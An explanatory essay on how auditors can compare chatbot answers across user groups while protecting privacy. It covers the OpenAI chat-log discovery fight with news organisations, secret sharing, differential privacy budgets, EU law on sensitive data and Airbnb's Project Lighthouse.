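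Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that the news organizations asked for a sample of 120 million chats in July 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed, and they accepted. In October OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' articles. A magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million, and a district judge upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

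The judges took users' privacy into account and found three safeguards sufficient: cutting the number of chats from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and restricting what the parties could do with the data through a protective order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) adds that the chats were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business customers.

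Sampling, the first safeguard, protects users less than it seems to. If OpenAI held 20 billion chats, the sample contained one in a thousand, and a user with 500 chats had a 39 percent chance of having at least one in it. Sampling makes it less likely that an outsider will see a particular chat, but it doesn't protect the people whose chats are selected. The district judge gave weight to the fact that these users had voluntarily given their data to OpenAI, but none of them had agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers see it.

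OpenAI complied, under controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant data. In March the magistrate judge ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs of ChatGPT's output (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the news organizations asked for sanctions against OpenAI, accusing it of hiding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They also complained that OpenAI had blacked out so much of the 20 million chats that the sample was unusable. OpenAI rejects the accusations and says it was protecting users (24matins, *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI*, 2026). On November 2 the case was still awaiting summary judgment (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

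Auditors of group differences don't need disclosure on this scale because they can choose the questions, whereas the plaintiffs had to look for copied articles in whatever people happened to ask. But OpenAI's offer to run the search itself is still relevant to audits. As Data Privacy and Security Insider points out, when one side controls the search tool, the other can't check whether the results are complete or test a different explanation. An auditor who accepted a company's own selection of chats would have the same problem.

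### Consent, thresholds and locked rooms

Consent is the simplest protection. Someone who agrees to put five questions to their chatbot and reads the answers before sending them knows fairly well what they are sharing, but someone who donates two years of chats can't remember everything in them. Under the GDPR, people can withdraw their consent later, but nobody can take back copies of the data that other researchers have already downloaded.

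Organizers can also refuse to publish figures about very small groups, as The Markup did when it left out items that had reached fewer than seven people. Such thresholds prevent the most obvious disclosures, but readers can sometimes get around them by subtraction. Suppose a table reports that 12 of 40 Polish-speaking volunteers got health advice mentioning HIV. One volunteer withdraws, and the corrected table says 11 of 39. Both groups are large enough to pass any reasonable threshold, but anyone who knows who withdrew can infer that this person's advice mentioned HIV. A threshold also fails when everyone in a group got the same answer, because anyone who knows that a person is in the group then knows what answer they got.

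Researchers who need the full text can work in a secure research environment, where the data stay on computers that a custodian controls. They log in, run their analysis and take out only results that the custodian has checked for personal details. Statistical offices already give researchers access to tax and health records this way. This approach suits questions about tone or missing warnings, which require somebody to read the answers. But the researchers still see private text, so privacy depends on who they are and how well the custodian supervises them.

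The custodian should be independent of the company. In the copyright case, the Times's experts examined OpenAI's data on machines that OpenAI supplied, and in 2024 their saved work was disrupted. OpenAI says that a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, that no data were lost and that the Times falsely accused it of destroying them. Whoever was right, auditors shouldn't have to rely on the company they are auditing to keep their computers working.

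### Counting answers without collecting them

Comparing groups on fixed questions doesn't require collecting any answers. Volunteers run the questions in their own accounts. A program on each volunteer's device checks the answer for a few features, such as whether it mentions a rent subsidy, and sends out only a 1 or a 0 for each. Volunteers also enter their age, race or first language into the program, so the company that runs the chatbot never learns these details.

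A single 1 can still be sensitive if the question is about HIV, but the organizers can arrange to see only totals. One method uses two servers run by different organizations:

1. The device picks a random number between 0 and 9,999, say 7,380, and sends it to the first server.
2. It sends the second server the number that has to be added to get the true value, ignoring multiples of 10,000. For a 1, that is 2,621, because 7,380 + 2,621 = 10,001.
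3. The device does this for every group in the study, and uses 0 as the true value for the groups the volunteer does not belong to.
4. Each server adds up the numbers it has received for each group.
5. The two organizations add their sums together and drop the multiples of 10,000. The random numbers cancel, leaving the number of people in each group whose answer mentioned the subsidy.

Each organization's server receives only random-looking numbers, and neither organization can tell which group a volunteer belongs to. The method fails if the two organizations secretly combine their records, so they should have little reason to trust each other. A university and a consumer group might be a suitable pair.

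The drawback is that nobody can go back to the answers, so researchers can't later count a feature they hadn't thought of at the start. If the program overlooks a subsidy because the chatbot used an unusual name for it, the totals will be wrong, and if this happens more often in one group, the comparison between groups will be misleading. Some volunteers would therefore have to agree to share their full answers so that people could check the program's work.

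### Adding noise to the totals

Exact totals remain open to the subtraction trick. Differential privacy prevents it by adding calibrated random noise to each published figure. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of answers that differ only in what one person got, and let *M* be the procedure that turns a set of answers into a published figure. The procedure is *ε*-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

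Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

A small *ε* (epsilon) means that the published figure would have been almost as likely if any one participant had received a different answer. At *ε* = 0.5, no result can be more than 1.65 times as likely with one answer as with the other. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an employee's chatbot mentioned depression. After reading the published figure, the employer could reasonably raise that estimate to 15.5 percent at most, even with complete information about every other participant.

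For a count, the usual method is to add a random number *x* from the Laplace distribution, which has the density

*p*(*x*) = (1/2*b*) e^(−|*x*|/*b*), with *b* = 1/*ε*.

One person can change a count by no more than 1, and this distribution is just wide enough to hide a change of that size. With *ε* = 0.5, *b* is 2 and the standard deviation of the noise is √2 × 2, or about 2.8 people. In the Polish example, the two published figures might be 14 and 9, or 10 and 13, and a reader could learn almost nothing from the difference about the volunteer who left.

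The noise is the same size in every group, so it matters far more in small groups. The table gives each error as a standard deviation in percentage points, assuming that 30 percent of the group got a particular answer.

| People in the group | Error from sampling | Error from the noise | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 10.2 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

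The noise added to protect privacy barely affects the results for a group of 1,000, because it is small compared with the sampling error. In a group of 20, the noise is larger than the sampling error, and the result is nearly useless. This is a problem because members of small groups are also the easiest to identify. A study that recruited 200 members of a minority would lose little accuracy.

The formula protects what each person was told. If membership in the group is itself secret, as it would be for people with HIV, the published group size needs noise too.

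### How questions use up the budget

Someone who could request the same count repeatedly, with fresh noise each time, could average the noise away. After 100 requests, the standard deviation of the average is under 0.3 people, which is small enough to work out the exact count. Differential privacy therefore sets a budget, which is a limit fixed in advance on the sum of the *ε* values of all figures based on the same people. Once the sum reaches that limit, no more figures about those people may be published.

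This happens quickly with the 22 hypotheses that Wang and colleagues tested. If each needed one count per group at *ε* = 0.5, the total would be 11. The published figures could then be almost 60,000 times as likely in one case as in the other, so the guarantee would no longer rule out the employer learning the truth. To keep the total at 0.5, the organizers would have to give each question 1/22 of the budget. The noise would grow to a standard deviation of 62 people, or 6.2 percentage points in a group of 1,000, which would hide most of the gaps worth finding. Repeating the 22 questions every month for a year under the same total would raise the standard deviation to 747 people, making the figures useless.

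There are several ways to publish more within the privacy budget. The counts for men and for women come from different people, so publishing both uses no more of anyone's budget than publishing one. For the same reason, organizers can recruit new volunteers each month, whose budgets are unused. Larger groups also reduce the effect of the noise, which for 22 questions would be only 0.6 points in a group of 10,000. Other kinds of noise grow roughly with the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself, but their privacy guarantee is slightly weaker.

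It also helps to test with invented users first, because this uses none of the privacy budget. The organizers could then involve volunteers only for the ten or so questions that showed the most worrying differences between answers.

The mathematics does not determine the right value of *ε*. The US Census Bureau allowed a total of 19.61 for the 2020 population figures used to draw electoral districts, a far weaker formal guarantee than 0.5. A company that chose the value itself could make it so large that it protected nobody, or so small that the noise hid every group difference. The regulator or independent body that chooses the questions should set the value and publish it with the results.

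### Collecting sensitive traits in order to find bias

Caution about collecting sensitive data can make it harder to compare users. For example, Claude keeps no notes about religion by default, which protects religious users but also leaves Anthropic without an obvious way to check whether they get worse answers.

EU law makes some of these comparisons harder than others. The GDPR gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, among other things, and generally forbids processing them without explicit consent or another specific legal ground. Age, gender, education and native language are not on the list, so an auditor can compare answers for people with good and poor English under the ordinary rules. An auditor can't avoid the stricter rules by guessing a protected trait, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that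 information from which someone can deduce such a trait gets special protection too.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, contains an exception that lets providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, process specially protected data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. They must also limit who can see the data and delete them once they have corrected the bias. An ordinary chatbot is not normally a high-risk system, so the exception did little to help with the comparisons discussed here.

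In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. It also proposed relaxing the condition from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The European Parliament and the EU's member states provisionally agreed in May 2026 to keep the stricter wording.

A wider exception would let a chatbot company look for bias, but it would not help an outside auditor much, because the 2024 text forbids the company from passing the protected data to anyone else. That rule is sensible for privacy, but it leaves the company to check itself unless auditors can work on its premises or collect the data from people who consent.

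### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb, the home-rental company, has already measured differences between racial groups without adding a race to anyone's account. Black guests had complained for years that hosts turned them down. In 2020 the company started Project Lighthouse in the United States, with advice from the civil rights organization Color Of Change, to find out how often this happened. In outline, it worked like this:

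1. Airbnb made its booking records less detailed, until each record looked the same as several others. This property is called *k*-anonymity, where *k* is the minimum number of identical records.
2. An outside contractor received profile photos and first names, but no booking records. It noted which race it thought other people would perceive.
3. The labels went back to Airbnb under code numbers that did not reveal the guests' accounts.
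4. Airbnb made sure that each set of matching records contained more than one perceived race. Otherwise, anyone who could place a guest in a set would also know how the contractor had labelled that guest.
5. Analysts compared how often guests of each perceived race managed to book.

Guests could opt out. According to figures Airbnb published in 2022, guests perceived as Black succeeded in 91.4 percent of their attempts to book in 2021, compared with 94.1 percent for guests perceived as white. This gap of 2.7 points means that attempts by guests perceived as Black failed almost one and a half times as often. Airbnb responded by letting more guests book without a host's approval.

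A chatbot company could copy Airbnb's separation of roles, so that the people who know users' race never see their chats and the people who analyse the answers never see names. But it would need a different label from perceived race, which suited Airbnb because a host who discriminates reacts to a photo and a name. A chatbot usually has no photo and reacts to what people write, so users' own descriptions of themselves, given voluntarily to an independent body, would be a better guide to who gets worse answers.

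AI answers are also harder to handle than bookings, because software would have to reduce each answer to a few features before Airbnb's first step was possible. And *k*-anonymity has no privacy budget to limit what someone can learn by combining several releases. Finally, Airbnb ran the project itself and decided what to publish. To its credit, it reported an embarrassing gap, but outsiders could not have repeated the analysis.

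### Privacy as an excuse

Critics suspect that AI companies invoke privacy to avoid scrutiny. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) lists reputation, competition and trade secrets, as well as privacy, among the reasons companies don't share chats with researchers. A company may also not want anyone to know that people use its product for unsavoury purposes. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger of the University of Vermont says that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn’t be collecting all this data to begin with".

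Some evidence supports this suspicion. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded where the data went. Seventeen sent information to at least one other company, and fifteen passed on the chat's web address or another code identifying it. Claude's website put keywords from the prompt in the page title, which exposed them to the provider of its customer-support window. Only three chatbots, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable text from the conversation itself to an outside analytics service, and none of them belongs to the largest developers. So the charge of hypocrisy fits some companies much better than others.

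In the copyright case, the newspapers say an OpenAI engineer testified in April that the company had already gathered about 78 million anonymized chats before the lawsuit and searched them for its own purposes (summarized in Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). If that is true, it undermines OpenAI's argument that retrieving and anonymizing chats was a heavy burden. The privacy concern could still be valid, because searching chats inside a company exposes people less than giving them to an opponent in court. OpenAI also fought an order to keep chats that users had deleted, which benefited users whatever the company's motives.

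When a company cites privacy, its motives matter less than which requests it refuses. Privacy is a good reason to withhold raw chats and a reasonable one to add noise to figures about small groups. It does not justify withholding results from tests with invented users, closing auditors' test accounts, or stopping volunteers from asking their own chatbots a fixed list of questions. OpenAI could publish its full name-swapping results for every model without revealing anything about a real person. A company that rejects these methods too needs to give another reason.
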